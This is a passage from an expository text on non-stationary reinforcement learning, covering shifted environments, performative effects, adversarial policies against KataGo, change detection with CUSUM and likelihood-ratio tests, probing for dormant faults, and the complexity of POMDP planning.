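Wibowo and colleagues tested each kind of change in a 30 × 30 grid, where an agent has to reach a target while avoiding ten obstacles. The agent sees only the area around it. They compared PPO and A2C, which learn from the current policy's latest experience, with DQN, which also reuses older experience. The researchers ran each experiment five times. In each run, they made one change after 250 attempts, and the agent kept learning for another 150.

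The table shows the average success rate at its lowest point after the change, followed by the rate at the end:

| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Initial state: agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | 29%, then 48% | 58%, then 81% | 33%, then 62% |
| Observation: view shifts by one cell in both directions | 17%, then 61% | 33%, then 65% | 54%, then 90% |
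| Execution: rounded action scores | 72%, then 77% | 76%, then 78% | 75%, then 83% |
| Transitions: obstacles move one cell per step | 66%, then 91% | 41%, then 44% | 29%, then 40% |
| Reward: new values for moves, collisions and the target | 46%, then 68% | 53%, then 61% | 50%, then 62% |

DQN ended highest after the obstacles began to move and after the rewards changed, A2C after the starting side changed, and PPO after the other two changes. The paper's own score, which combines average success, final success and speed of recovery, ranks the same methods first. Someone choosing a method by its performance before the change would have picked DQN, but DQN finished last of the three when the view shifted.

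PPO was still improving when that shift came, so its 90% afterward partly reflects ordinary progress. For all three methods, every change, including the rounding of action scores, lowered success compared with agents that faced no change.

The reward results are harder to interpret. Before the change, the policy received a reward of 10 for reaching the target and a penalty of 0.0001 for each move. Afterwards, the reward was 1 and the penalty was 0.1, so ten moves cancelled out the reward for reaching the target. Some of the fall in success may therefore come from the new incentives rather than a failure to adapt.

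It is also hard to tell how quickly the policies failed, because each success rate is an average over the last 50 attempts and a single attempt can move it by at most two percentage points. The paper's measure of immediate impact compares the rates just before and just after the change, so it can't reveal a sudden collapse. For DQN, a new starting side had an immediate impact of only two points, although the success rate later fell from 96% to 29%.

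DQN took an average of 91 attempts to return to 90% success after the obstacles began to move, and about 128 after the view shifted. These averages count an experiment that never recovered as 150 attempts and one that needed no recovery as zero. This way of counting makes A2C look about as good as DQN after the obstacles began to move, with an average of 90 attempts, although A2C ended at 44% success.

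Results varied widely between the five repetitions, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The researchers also tested only one strength of each change, so the table can't show whether changed observations are generally more harmful than changed rewards. All the agents kept learning, an advantage a frozen policy would not have.

Wibowo and colleagues also classified the tests in eleven earlier studies. Seven studies changed the initial state and seven changed the transitions (three changed both), but none changed the observation mechanism or the execution of the policy. The eleven studies are illustrations, not a systematic sample, and benchmarks such as RL-ViGen and Robust-Gymnasium do alter camera views or add noise to observations. The omission is still serious for a health authority, because a policy that handled new variants well in evaluation could respond wrongly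 to case counts after a testing campaign.

### Changes that the policy causes

Exogenous shocks happen regardless of what the policy does, but the world can also change because people respond to the policy. If a city closes shops whenever confirmed cases pass 100, residents may rush to the shops when the count reaches 95, or avoid getting tested.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, model this by letting the rules depend on the policy in use. Deploying policy π produces an MDP with its own transition rule P_π and reward function r_π. Let V(π′; π) be the expected return of policy π′ in the world that π produces. A policy π is performatively optimal if it maximises V(π; π), its return in its own world. It is performatively stable if

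V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every policy π′

so that no other policy would do better in the world that π has produced. A developer who retrains on data from that world has no reason to change a stable policy, even if a different policy would have produced a better world.

Mandal and colleagues show the difference with a single state and two actions. If the policy chooses action a with probability θ, then a earns ½ − εθ and b earns ½ + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. For ε = 0.2, a policy that always chooses b earns 0.5 per step. It is stable because a would also earn 0.5. A policy that chooses a a quarter of the time earns

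0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.525

which is the best possible, but it is not stable. Its data show b earning more than a, so retraining drops a altogether, and the reward falls back to 0.5.

Occasional surprise shop closures could work like action a. Each does more harm than good on the day, but the prospect of one keeps people careful on days when shops stay open. A government that retrained its policy on the results would see better results on open days, abolish the closures and then lose the caution they had produced.

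After an exogenous shock such as a new variant, a policy retrained on the new data can remain suitable until the next shock, but if people are responding to the policy, each retrained version changes their behaviour again. However, Mandal and colleagues assume that the same policy always produces the same world. Under that assumption, a government could in principle learn how people respond and plan for it.

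#### Does repeated retraining settle down?

Mandal and colleagues prove that it can if the world responds gradually. Their condition limits how much the rewards and transitions may change when the policy changes how often it visits each state and takes each action. The training objective also needs a penalty of strength λ, which discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. With S states, retraining converges if

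λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where ε_r and ε_p measure the sensitivity of the rewards and transitions.

This can require an enormous penalty. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.99, ε_r = 0 and ε_p = 0.01, λ must exceed about 19 billion. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the total discounted reward is at most 100, so the penalty would far outweigh it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may stabilize with a much smaller penalty. Still, the theorem gives little assurance for long-term problems like this one.

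Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the assumption that the environment responds gradually to a deployed policy, which can fail when other agents suddenly switch strategies. The method deploys a mixture of policies, drawing one at random at the start of each run. However the environment responds, a learning algorithm can make the mixture locally stable, up to a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T deployed policies.

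Local stability weights a possible improvement in each state by how often the current policies visit that state. It can therefore miss a better plan that requires changing several decisions in a row and leads to states the current policies rarely reach. Mandal constructs a chain of states in which a mixture is perfectly locally stable, but another policy would do better by a fixed margin. Even with mixtures, ruling out all such alternatives requires a limit on how much the transitions can vary between policies. A gap proportional to that limit may remain, and no algorithm that learns only from its own runs is guaranteed to remove it.

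Stability may also be the wrong goal, as the surprise closures suggest. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for pursuing stable but suboptimal policies, and aims for the performatively optimal policy instead. Mandal notes that reaching it is guaranteed only under further conditions on the problem.

### Opponents who exploit a fixed policy

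An opponent in a game is trying to make the policy fail, unlike residents who avoid testing. If the policy is frozen, the opponent faces a stationary problem and can use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for the policy's weaknesses.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against a fixed copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers could query its neural network but could not see the weights. One adversary, trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversaries lost even to amateurs.

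One adversary got the Go program KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This adversary was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing when this could change the result, and trained another adversary. This one let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 72% of games even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts could learn this strategy and use it against several other superhuman programs.

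KataGo observes the whole board, so partial observability did not cause these defeats. For KataGo, the opponent's replies are part of the transition dynamics, and those replies changed between training and use. KataGo trained against opponents that played as it did, so it had little experience of strategies that only work against its mistakes.

*Exploitability* measures this weakness as how much more reward the best possible opponent gets against a policy than it would get against perfect play. Nobody can calculate it exactly for Go, but a successful adversary gives a lower bound. Other researchers have since looked for ways to find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game situations that expose a policy's mistakes and doesn't need to train an adversary.

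#### Attempts to repair the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the resulting versions never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against a defended version, the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute that the defence had used. Another adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

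They also alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it at the same search level. A new adversary that had never met the earlier defenders used less than 5% of the defender's training compute and won 81% of games when the final defender searched 512 positions per move. More search helped the defender and increased the compute needed to attack it, but the defence did not remove the weakness.

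For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, with a vision transformer. Ring attacks beat that version too, so the convolutional design can't be the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn to judge these rings correctly. Most of the reliable attacks they found were variations on the ring. People could defend against each variation equally well, but KataGo's defences against one variation did not reliably work against others.

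## How soon can a change be detected?

Wibowo and colleagues made the changes in their grid themselves, so they knew when each one happened. A hospital or a city government has to infer a change from its own data, where a run of bad luck can look like a change. Suppose a policy normally succeeds in 90% of episodes (complete runs of the task). Ten episodes will include three or more failures about 7% of the time even if nothing has changed, and about 32% of the time if the success rate has fallen to 80%. Ten episodes are therefore too few to tell whether the rate has fallen, and a detector has to accumulate evidence over more of them.

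### Adding up the evidence

A standard detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Let p₀(x) be the probability of outcome x before the change and p₁(x) its probability afterwards. Each outcome adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running sum that starts at zero and never goes below it:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + log[p₁(x_n) / p₀(x_n)])

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

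In a test for a fall in success rate from 90% to 80%, each failure adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the sum, because failure is twice as likely at the new rate. Each success subtracts about 0.12. At the old rate, these steps average −0.037 per episode, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At the new rate they average +0.044, and the sum climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long good period could push the sum so far down that it would hide a later decline.

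A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection, because the sum takes longer to reach it after a real change. With h = 4, six failures in a row raise an alarm, which will sometimes happen by chance. With h = 9.2, it takes fourteen in a row, which is much less likely to happen by chance.

### How the delay depends on the size of the change

The average amount that each outcome adds after the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old:

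D = Σ_x p₁(x) log[p₁(x) / p₀(x)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. To first order, the delay is

delay ≈ log(mean time between false alarms) / D

Setting the threshold h to the logarithm of the desired time between false alarms guarantees at least that time. After the change, the sum rises towards h by D per episode, so detection takes about h/D episodes. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no detector can improve on this ratio in the worst case as false alarms become rarer.

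The table gives the delay in episodes for three falls from a 90% success rate:

| New success rate | D | One false alarm per 1,000 episodes | Per 10,000 | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.012 | 565 | 753 | 941 |
| 80% | 0.044 | 156 | 207 | 259 |
| 50% | 0.511 | 14 | 18 | 23 |

When the success rate falls from 90% to 80%, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 52 episodes to the detection delay. Halving the fall from ten points to five more than triples the delay. Smaller falls can also cause more failures before the alarm. At one false alarm per 10,000 episodes, a fall to 50% causes about 7 extra failures before the alarm, a fall to 80% about 21, and a fall to 85% about 38.

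The rule is rough, and here it gives a higher threshold than necessary. With h = 9.2 and a fall to 80%, a closer calculation gives an average of about 370,000 episodes between false alarms, far more than the 10,000 required. Lowering h to about 5.6 reduces that average to 10,000 and cuts the detection delay to about 110 episodes.

All these figures count verified outcomes. If people check only a tenth of outcomes, chosen at random, the 207 episodes become about 2,070 and the 18 become about 180, assuming the limit on false alarms stays at one per 10,000 verified outcomes. If the limit is instead one per 10,000 episodes, checked or not, the detector can use a lower threshold, and a fall to 80% takes about 1,560 episodes to detect. Outcomes that arrive late add to the delay, so a hospital that monitors 90-day survival, the outcome used in the AI Clinician's reward, must wait another 90 days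 for the last result it needs.

### When nobody knows the new success rate

CUSUM requires the success rate after the change, which is usually unknown. The generalised likelihood ratio test estimates this rate from the data. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this test and one other. A bandit is a decision problem in which the agent's actions earn rewards but don't affect what it faces next.

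The test tries every point k at which a record of n outcomes could split in two. If m₁ is the success rate before the split, m₂ the rate after it and m the rate overall, the score is

k × kl(m₁, m) + (n − k) × kl(m₂, m)

where kl is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two success rates. The test raises an alarm if any split scores above a threshold.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 episodes and then in 80% of the next 200. The split at the true change scores 7.1. If both rates were known in advance, the log-likelihood ratios of those 200 episodes would sum to 8.9, so not knowing the rates weakens the evidence. If the policy had run for only 200 episodes before the change, the score would be 4.0. A newly deployed policy is therefore harder to monitor, because it has few episodes from which to estimate its normal success rate. Gerogiannis and colleagues account for this by counting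 the outcomes that a detector needs before a change as well as after it.

Gerogiannis and colleagues' comparison with an earlier method, MASTER, shows that the choice of detector matters. MASTER signals a change when losses exceed what theory allows in a stationary problem. They cite work showing that its thresholds prevent detection over practical run lengths, and other work that found an error in its published proof. Their own method monitors average rewards directly and restarts a learning algorithm after each alarm. They report that it consistently beat earlier methods in nine bandit settings.

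That result may not carry over to reinforcement learning in general. The analysis assumes independent outcomes, but in an MDP one step's outcome affects the next. If the policy is still learning, its improvement also changes the success rate.

### What should the detector monitor?

Monitoring success rates is often slow because an episode of 100 steps gives only one outcome. A developer can instead train a model to predict the next state and monitor its errors, which gives 100 measurements per episode. An out-of-distribution monitor also scores each step by how much its observation differs from the training data. Neither method needs anyone to verify outcomes. But consecutive steps tend to be similar, so a threshold that treats them as independent will raise too many false alarms.

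Each type of monitor has different blind spots:

| Monitor | Changes it can reveal | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Worse recorded results | Changes that the rewards record late, wrongly or not at all |
| Prediction error | New effects of the actions that the policy takes | Changes in the reward alone |
| Unfamiliar observations | New kinds of scene or measurement | Familiar scenes in which actions have new effects |

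In the corridor with the jammed lock, every position looks the same as before, so an out-of-distribution monitor would not raise an alarm. The model's predictions would be wrong only at the door. Rewards would also fall, because the frozen policy keeps walking to a door that usually stays shut.

Rewards can be misleading when they depend on the same faulty measurements as the policy. If residents start testing themselves at home and the city's reward is based on confirmed infections, the recorded reward improves while the epidemic grows. Hospital admissions would be a better check, but they would show the change later. If the government adds a penalty for lost school days to the reward, the prediction errors stay the same because the epidemic itself hasn't changed.

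Out-of-distribution monitors can also raise an alarm when the rules have not changed. An unusually large wave may produce case counts that never occurred in training, even if infections spread exactly as the simulator assumed. The best policy is then unchanged, but the alarm may still be useful because the trained policy may never have learned what to do with such counts.

### Looking for a change in old records

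A developer who wants to train a policy on records also needs to know which of them still describe the present. Li and colleagues developed a test for this. Its null hypothesis is that the optimal Q-function stayed the same throughout the period. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. This function determines the best policy, so the test ignores changes that don't matter for the decision.

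For each candidate time u between the start T₀ and the end T, the method estimates Q separately from the records before and after u. The main test statistic is the largest value, over all u, of

√[(u − T₀)(T − u)] / (T − T₀) × average |Q_before(s, a) − Q_after(s, a)|

where the average covers the recorded states and actions. The weight in front is 0.5 for a split in the middle and 0.3 for a split a tenth of the way from either end, where one of the estimates has little data behind it. The method excludes splits even closer to the ends. Two other versions of the test use the largest difference over all states and actions instead of the average, and one of these divides each difference by its standard error.

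Some difference will appear even in a stationary problem, because the estimates contain noise. Li and colleagues therefore simulate the statistic 2,000 times by multiplying the estimation errors by random numbers. The p-value is the share of simulated values above the observed one. To find the latest change, they apply the test to longer and longer periods ending in the present, until it rejects stationarity. A policy can then be trained on the longest recent period that passed the test.

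In simulations, the tests usually kept false positives near the intended 5% and detected abrupt changes more easily than gradual ones. One set of simulations, designed to resemble a health study, had a change at step 25 of 50. The tests rejected stationarity too often for the period that began exactly at the change, because the mix of states took about five steps to settle. The estimated change points clustered around step 30. A developer using this method would have lost about five steps of usable data but would not have trained on outdated records.

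#### The Intern Health Study

Li and colleagues applied the test to a 2018 study of medical interns in the United States. Each week, each intern had a 25% chance of receiving app messages encouraging physical activity, and a wearable device counted their steps. Because this assignment was random, hidden confounding of the kind found in hospital records was not a problem. The concern was that interns might get used to the messages, or tire of them, and stop responding.

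The researchers trained policies on the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how well they would perform. They used a separate policy for each of three medical specialties. The table gives the estimated average daily steps, with the range covering discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95:

| Specialty | Interns | Latest change found | Trained on all 22 weeks | Trained on data after the change |
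|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | About 6 weeks before the end | 8,108–8,128 | 8,237–8,296 |
| Paediatrics | 211 | About 5 weeks before the end | 7,925–7,960 | 7,849–7,883 |
| Family practice | 125 | None | 7,984–8,063 | Same |

Discarding old data raised the estimated daily step count by about 130 to 170 in emergency medicine, but lowered it by about 40 to 110 in paediatrics. Li and colleagues think paediatrics had at least two changes, and that the most recent conditions resembled those before the earlier one. If so, the old data were still useful, and the policy trained on five weeks of data had too little to learn from. Data from before a correctly detected change can therefore be worth keeping. The differences are small, at most about 2% of daily steps, and are estimated from four weeks of data.

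This test is designed for occasional checks of existing records. Rerunning it every week at the 5% level would produce a false alarm about once every 20 weeks if the results were independent. CUSUM avoids this problem because its threshold accounts for continuous monitoring.

### Changes that leave the data the same

A large change can cause zero divergence in the data a detector uses. By the delay rule, such a change has an infinite detection delay.

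Wibowo and colleagues' mirrored camera is an example. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, because the change in where it starts and the change in the camera cancel out. A detector that compares only starting observations can't detect these changes, no matter how many episodes it compares. But a single step may be enough if the agent moves left and the image shows it moving right. A detector must therefore record actions and observations together.

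A change cannot be detected while the policy never takes the action that would reveal it. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call this dormant drift. Suppose one of a robot's motors has lost 65% of its strength, so that a command of 1 now has the effect of 0.35. If the current task never uses that motor, the policy always sends it a command of 0, and 0.35 × 0 is still 0. Every sequence of states and actions then has the same probability as with a healthy motor, so the rewards, observations, prediction errors and any other statistic a detector could compute have the same distributions as before. The fault matters only when a new task needs the motor.

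A city could have the same problem with lockdowns. If its government hasn't imposed one for a year, it can't tell from that year's case counts whether residents would still comply.

### Probing for hidden faults

The remedy is to take an otherwise unnecessary action and see whether it still has the expected effect. In Nguyen and Huynh's method, a probe is a short sequence of commands that targets one motor. Two models predict the response, one for a healthy motor and one for a motor with a known fault. The method measures how far the actual response departs from the healthy prediction toward the faulty one, then sorts this score into one of five categories.

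The method uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which motor, if any, is faulty, based on the category. It then chooses the probe with the largest expected reduction in risk per unit of cost. If the category favours a fault, the method also uses the exact score to estimate how much strength the motor has left. This estimate never affects the search for the faulty motor, so an error in it can't misdirect the search. After an alarm, the method can make up to two more probes to improve the estimate.

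The policy then multiplies its motor commands by E[G] / E[G²], where G is the motor's uncertain remaining strength. If G is known to be 0.35, the multiplier is about 2.9, which restores the full effect as long as the motor can accept the larger command. If the motor is equally likely to be healthy (G = 1) or at 0.35, the multiplier is only 1.2, because a full correction would badly overdrive a healthy motor.

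#### How many faults did the probes find?

Nguyen and Huynh tested the method on six simulated robots. Before the new task, each robot used only one motor. In 80% of trials, one of the idle motors dropped to 35% of its strength. The method could probe once every five rounds, and it had 15 to 35 rounds between the fault and the new task. The researchers compared it with random probing and six other ways of choosing probes, all with the same budget:

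| Robot | Idle motors | Faults found by random probing | Best of the other methods | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 2 | 88% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 8.5% | 33.5% | 75% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 30.5% | 77% | 73.5% |
| Ant | 7 | 8.5% | 32.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3.5% | 24% | 16.5% |

Probing works well when there are few places to look. With 16 idle motors and time for about three to seven probes, even the best method missed three quarters of the faults. More time helped in a separate test on four of the robots, where the new method found 20% of faults with two chances to probe after the fault, 48% with four and 69% with six.

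After detecting a fault, a method must also estimate how severe it is. On Hopper, the new method tied for the highest detection rate, but it averaged 0.994 on the new tasks, where 1 is a perfect score, compared with 0.892 for the best competitor, because it better estimated the motor's remaining strength. The advantage shrank for mild faults, whose effects are hard to distinguish from noise.

#### Can the policy be trusted with the next task?

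For every possible next task, the method also produces a readiness certificate, a lower limit on the score that the corrected policy should reach. The limit is

L = μ − σ√[(1 − α) / α]

where μ is the predicted score, σ its standard deviation and α the accepted chance of falling below the limit. With α = 0.10, the square root is 3. A predicted score of 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a limit of 0.88, which is above the required 0.85, so the policy may do the task. With a standard deviation of 0.04 the limit is 0.82, and a fallback takes over.

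The formula holds for any distribution with the stated mean and standard deviation, but the method has to estimate both from its own models. In a test on four of the robots, the violation rate was 15.4%, which was the lowest of all the methods but above the 10% that the certificates allow. In two simulated walking tasks, with faults of a severity that the method had not been calibrated for, the rate was 26.7%, even though the method chose the fallback 64% of the time. Certificates of this kind are therefore useful for comparing tasks, but they do not yet reliably keep violations within the stated limit.

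The experiments also made probing easier than it would be in practice. At most one motor was faulty, the method had a suitable probe for every motor, and each probe began from a saved simulator state, which a real robot can't return to after a probe makes it fall over.

#### The cost of probing

Nguyen and Huynh applied a penalty of 0.01 for each step of a probe, so an eight-step probe lost 0.08, about a twelfth of the score for a perfect task. Increasing the size of the probe's commands from 0.10 to 0.35 reduced the average error in the estimated strength from 0.26 to 0.18. In a real machine, however, stronger commands to a motor that may be faulty could do more damage.

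The same tradeoff arises when an agent settles on one action and stops trying the others. Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that the agent can then miss changes in those other actions, so their method tries a small set of actions on a fixed schedule. The set need not always include every action. For example, if each action is a choice of 5 items out of 50 and the agent sees how each chosen item performs, ten actions with no items in common cover all 50.

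How often to probe depends on how often changes occur and how much reward the policy loses by missing them. Suppose trying a neglected action loses 1 unit of reward, and once every 10,000 episodes on average, that action becomes better than the usual one by 0.5 units per episode. If a single try reveals the change, trying the action every m episodes loses 1/m per episode, and waiting to discover the change loses an average of 0.5 × (m/2) / 10,000 per episode. The total loss is lowest at m = 200, where the two losses are equal and add up to 0.01 per episode. If results are noisy, one try is not enough, and both losses rise.

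These calculations assume that the harm a probe does is known and acceptable. A hospital can't ethically withhold a treatment it believes in to check that the treatment still works, although it can randomise patients when doctors are truly unsure. A city could test compliance by locking down one district for a week, but shops there would lose a week's trade, and residents might become less willing to comply with the next lockdown.

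## How much can a policy infer from its past observations?

Even without probing, a policy may be able to infer a good deal more from the observations it already has. To use all the information in them, it would have to compute its belief (the probability of each hidden state) exactly with Bayes' rule, then choose the best action for that belief. If the environment's rules are known, updating the belief takes little computation, about a hundred multiplications per step with ten hidden states. Planning takes much more, because the value of an action depends on every belief the policy might hold later.

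### What the exact answer costs

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, even when the rules are known and the run has a fixed length. This makes it as hard as any problem solvable with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites results showing that accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in the worst case. If the run has no last step, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given value.

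When the rules are unknown, the agent also needs enough data to learn them. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 proof that the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with the length of each run. In the difficult cases, as with a combination lock, only one sequence of actions leads to a better result at the end. The agent's observations along the way don't show whether its actions so far are right, so it has to try the sequences one by one.

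A city that tests only some of its residents might hope to avoid this, because each test reveals part of the true state. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information*, prove that partial information of this kind is not enough in general. In their model the state has several components, and at each step the agent chooses some of them to see exactly. With A actions, H steps and an accepted error of ε, learning can still take on the order of

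A^(H−1) / ε²

runs. For three actions, twelve weekly decisions and an error of 0.1, that is about 18 million epidemics. Looking at different components in turn doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose each of two components is a fresh coin flip every week, and the agent is on the right path only if the two match. Seeing either one alone then reveals nothing, however many weeks the agent combines.

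### Conditions that make the problem easier

These are worst cases, and some are very artificial. Golowich and colleagues point out that a simple version of the 1987 proof uses problems where the agent receives no observations about the hidden state. Researchers have therefore looked for conditions on the observations that make planning or learning manageable.

#### Weakly revealing observations

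Liu and colleagues require each hidden state to produce a distribution of observations that no combination of other states can reproduce. Suppose infections in the city are low, medium or high, and confirmed cases rise in 10%, 50% or 90% of weeks respectively. Any two of these levels are easy to tell apart over time. But a single week's observation fails the condition, because a medium level and an even chance of low or high both give a 50% probability of a rise.

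The condition also has a version that uses several consecutive observations. If the level stays the same for two weeks, an even mixture of low and high gives two matching weeks (both rises or both falls) with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, compared with 50% for a medium level, so two weeks together can satisfy the condition even though one week does not. This version covers problems with more hidden states than possible observations.

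Under this condition, Liu and colleagues prove that a simple algorithm learns a near-optimal policy from a polynomial number of runs. The algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. It picks the model with the highest achievable reward, follows that model's best policy for a run and adds the results to the data. If the model overestimates the reward, the new data tend to rule it out. The algorithm is efficient in data but not in computation, because it has to solve a hard planning problem every time it picks a model.

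Whether the city meets the condition depends on what it measures. If it has only case counts, 1,000 infections at a 10% detection rate and 200 at 50% both appear as about 100 cases, and if both outbreaks grow at the same rate, they may keep looking alike for weeks. Hospital admissions can distinguish them, because the number of people who become seriously ill doesn't depend on testing. The theorem's guarantee also depends on the number of runs, and a city has only one epidemic at a time, so the guarantee is more relevant to training in a simulator than to learning during an outbreak.

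#### Observability

Golowich and colleagues use a condition that makes planning easier as well. Two clearly different beliefs must predict clearly different observations:

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

Here b and b′ are any two beliefs, Ob and Ob′ are the observation probabilities they imply, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. The number γ measures how informative the observations are. In the earlier outbreak example, cases rise in 30% of weeks if the outbreak is contained and 80% if it is spreading, which gives γ = 0.5. Wider testing changed these figures to 10% and 95%, which raised γ to 0.85.

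The condition helps because an agent with informative observations gradually corrects a wrong starting belief. Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected error in the belief shrinks exponentially, so a policy that uses only recent observations and actions can do almost as well as one that uses the full history. In one of their bounds, the length of history needed is proportional to 1/γ⁴, so raising γ from 0.5 to 0.85 shortens it about eightfold. The condition restricts only the observations, and a government has more control over its testing than over how a virus spreads.

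The planning time becomes quasi-polynomial, between polynomial and exponential. For a problem of size n = 1,000, an exponential count such as 2ⁿ has 302 digits, while a quasi-polynomial one such as n^(log₂ n) has 30. This is a huge improvement, but the algorithm is still far too slow to run. Golowich and colleagues also show that, under a standard conjecture, no algorithm can do substantially better on all such problems. The planning result is valuable because it explains why short memories can work.

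A companion paper, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022), extends the result to unknown rules. This is difficult because the agent has to explore every reachable hidden state without seeing which states it has visited. The paper's algorithm looks for a small set of policies whose observation probabilities can be combined to reproduce those of any other policy. Following each of these policies in turn also covers the hidden states.

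The city with low, medium and high infections does not satisfy observability, because "certainly medium" and "half low, half high" are very different beliefs that lead to the same predicted observations. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can still take close to exponential time if the only guarantee is that every pair of states looks different.

#### Decodability

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) uses a weaker condition than observability. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some guessing rule, possibly a random one, can identify the hidden state from the current observation alone with probability at least ρ, whatever that state is. In the three-level city, the best rule after a fall in cases is to guess "low" with probability 53% and "medium" otherwise. After a rise, it is to guess "high" with probability 53% and "medium" otherwise. This rule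 is right 47% of the time at each level, so the city is decodable with ρ = 0.47 even though it is not observable.

In the proof, a hypothetical agent makes such a guess every week. The chance that its last eight guesses were all wrong is at most 0.53⁸, or about 0.6%. If the agent knew which week's guess was the most recent correct one, it could start from that state, follow the actions and observations since then, and ignore everything earlier. It doesn't know, so it keeps a probability for each possible week. This gives a compact approximation of the belief and again allows planning in quasi-polynomial time.

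Dobson and colleagues prove that every observable POMDP is also decodable, with a constant that depends on γ. Decodability is easier to check, because a computer can find the best ρ quickly, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard. Their result covers planning with known rules, so a city would still have to learn how the epidemic spreads.

#### Testing part of the population

Shi and colleagues identify two kinds of problem in which seeing only some components is enough. In the first, the agent also receives noisy information about the components it did not choose. A city probably has some of this information, because an infected person's untested neighbours are more likely to be infected, and sewage samples and hospital admissions cover people who never take a test. In the second, each component changes independently of the others, and the agent can adapt its choice of what to observe only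 in restricted ways. An epidemic fails the independence condition because people infect one another, though the condition might hold approximately for towns with little travel between them.

### The price of delay

Even a perfect measurement may arrive too late. Suppose hospital admissions show the exact number of infections ten days late, and infections grow by 20% a day. By the time the government learns the number, infections have multiplied by 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2. If the government plans to lock down at 1,000 infections and waits for admissions to show that many, it will lock down at about 6,200.

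A policy with memory can correct for this by projecting the old number forward, as Wan and colleagues do in their simulations. The correction is only as accurate as the estimated growth rate. If growth could be anywhere from 15% to 25% a day, 1,000 infections ten days ago mean between 4,000 and 9,300 today. A change in the growth rate within those ten days can cause a larger error. If people began to stay at home five days ago and infections have since fallen by 5% a day, the true growth factor is 1.2⁵ × 0.95⁵ ≈ 1.9, and the projected factor of 6.2 is more than three times too high. The policy can't detect the mistake from admissions yet, because they all reflect infections from before the change.

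Delay also shows that the conditions above are sufficient but not necessary. In a POMDP with delayed data, the state has to include the last ten days of infections as well as today's. Today's admissions give no direct information about the newer days, so the problem fails observability, and someone who sees only the oldest figure is unlikely to guess all the others. But if the rules are known and the oldest figure is exact, the belief about today depends only on that figure and the actions taken since. With ten possible infection levels and three actions, there are 10 × 3¹⁰ = 590,490 combinations, which an ordinary computer can handle.

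### Memory learned in simulation

When the rules are unknown or the state is too large for Bayes' rule, developers usually train a network to decide for itself what to remember. A recurrent policy keeps a list of numbers h, which it updates at each step from the previous list, the last action and the new observation:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The policy then chooses its next action from h_t. Training adjusts f and the rule for choosing actions together to increase the return. It does not require h_t to encode a belief, so the network stores whatever information helped it earn reward in training. That information may reasonably approximate the belief, or it may be much less.

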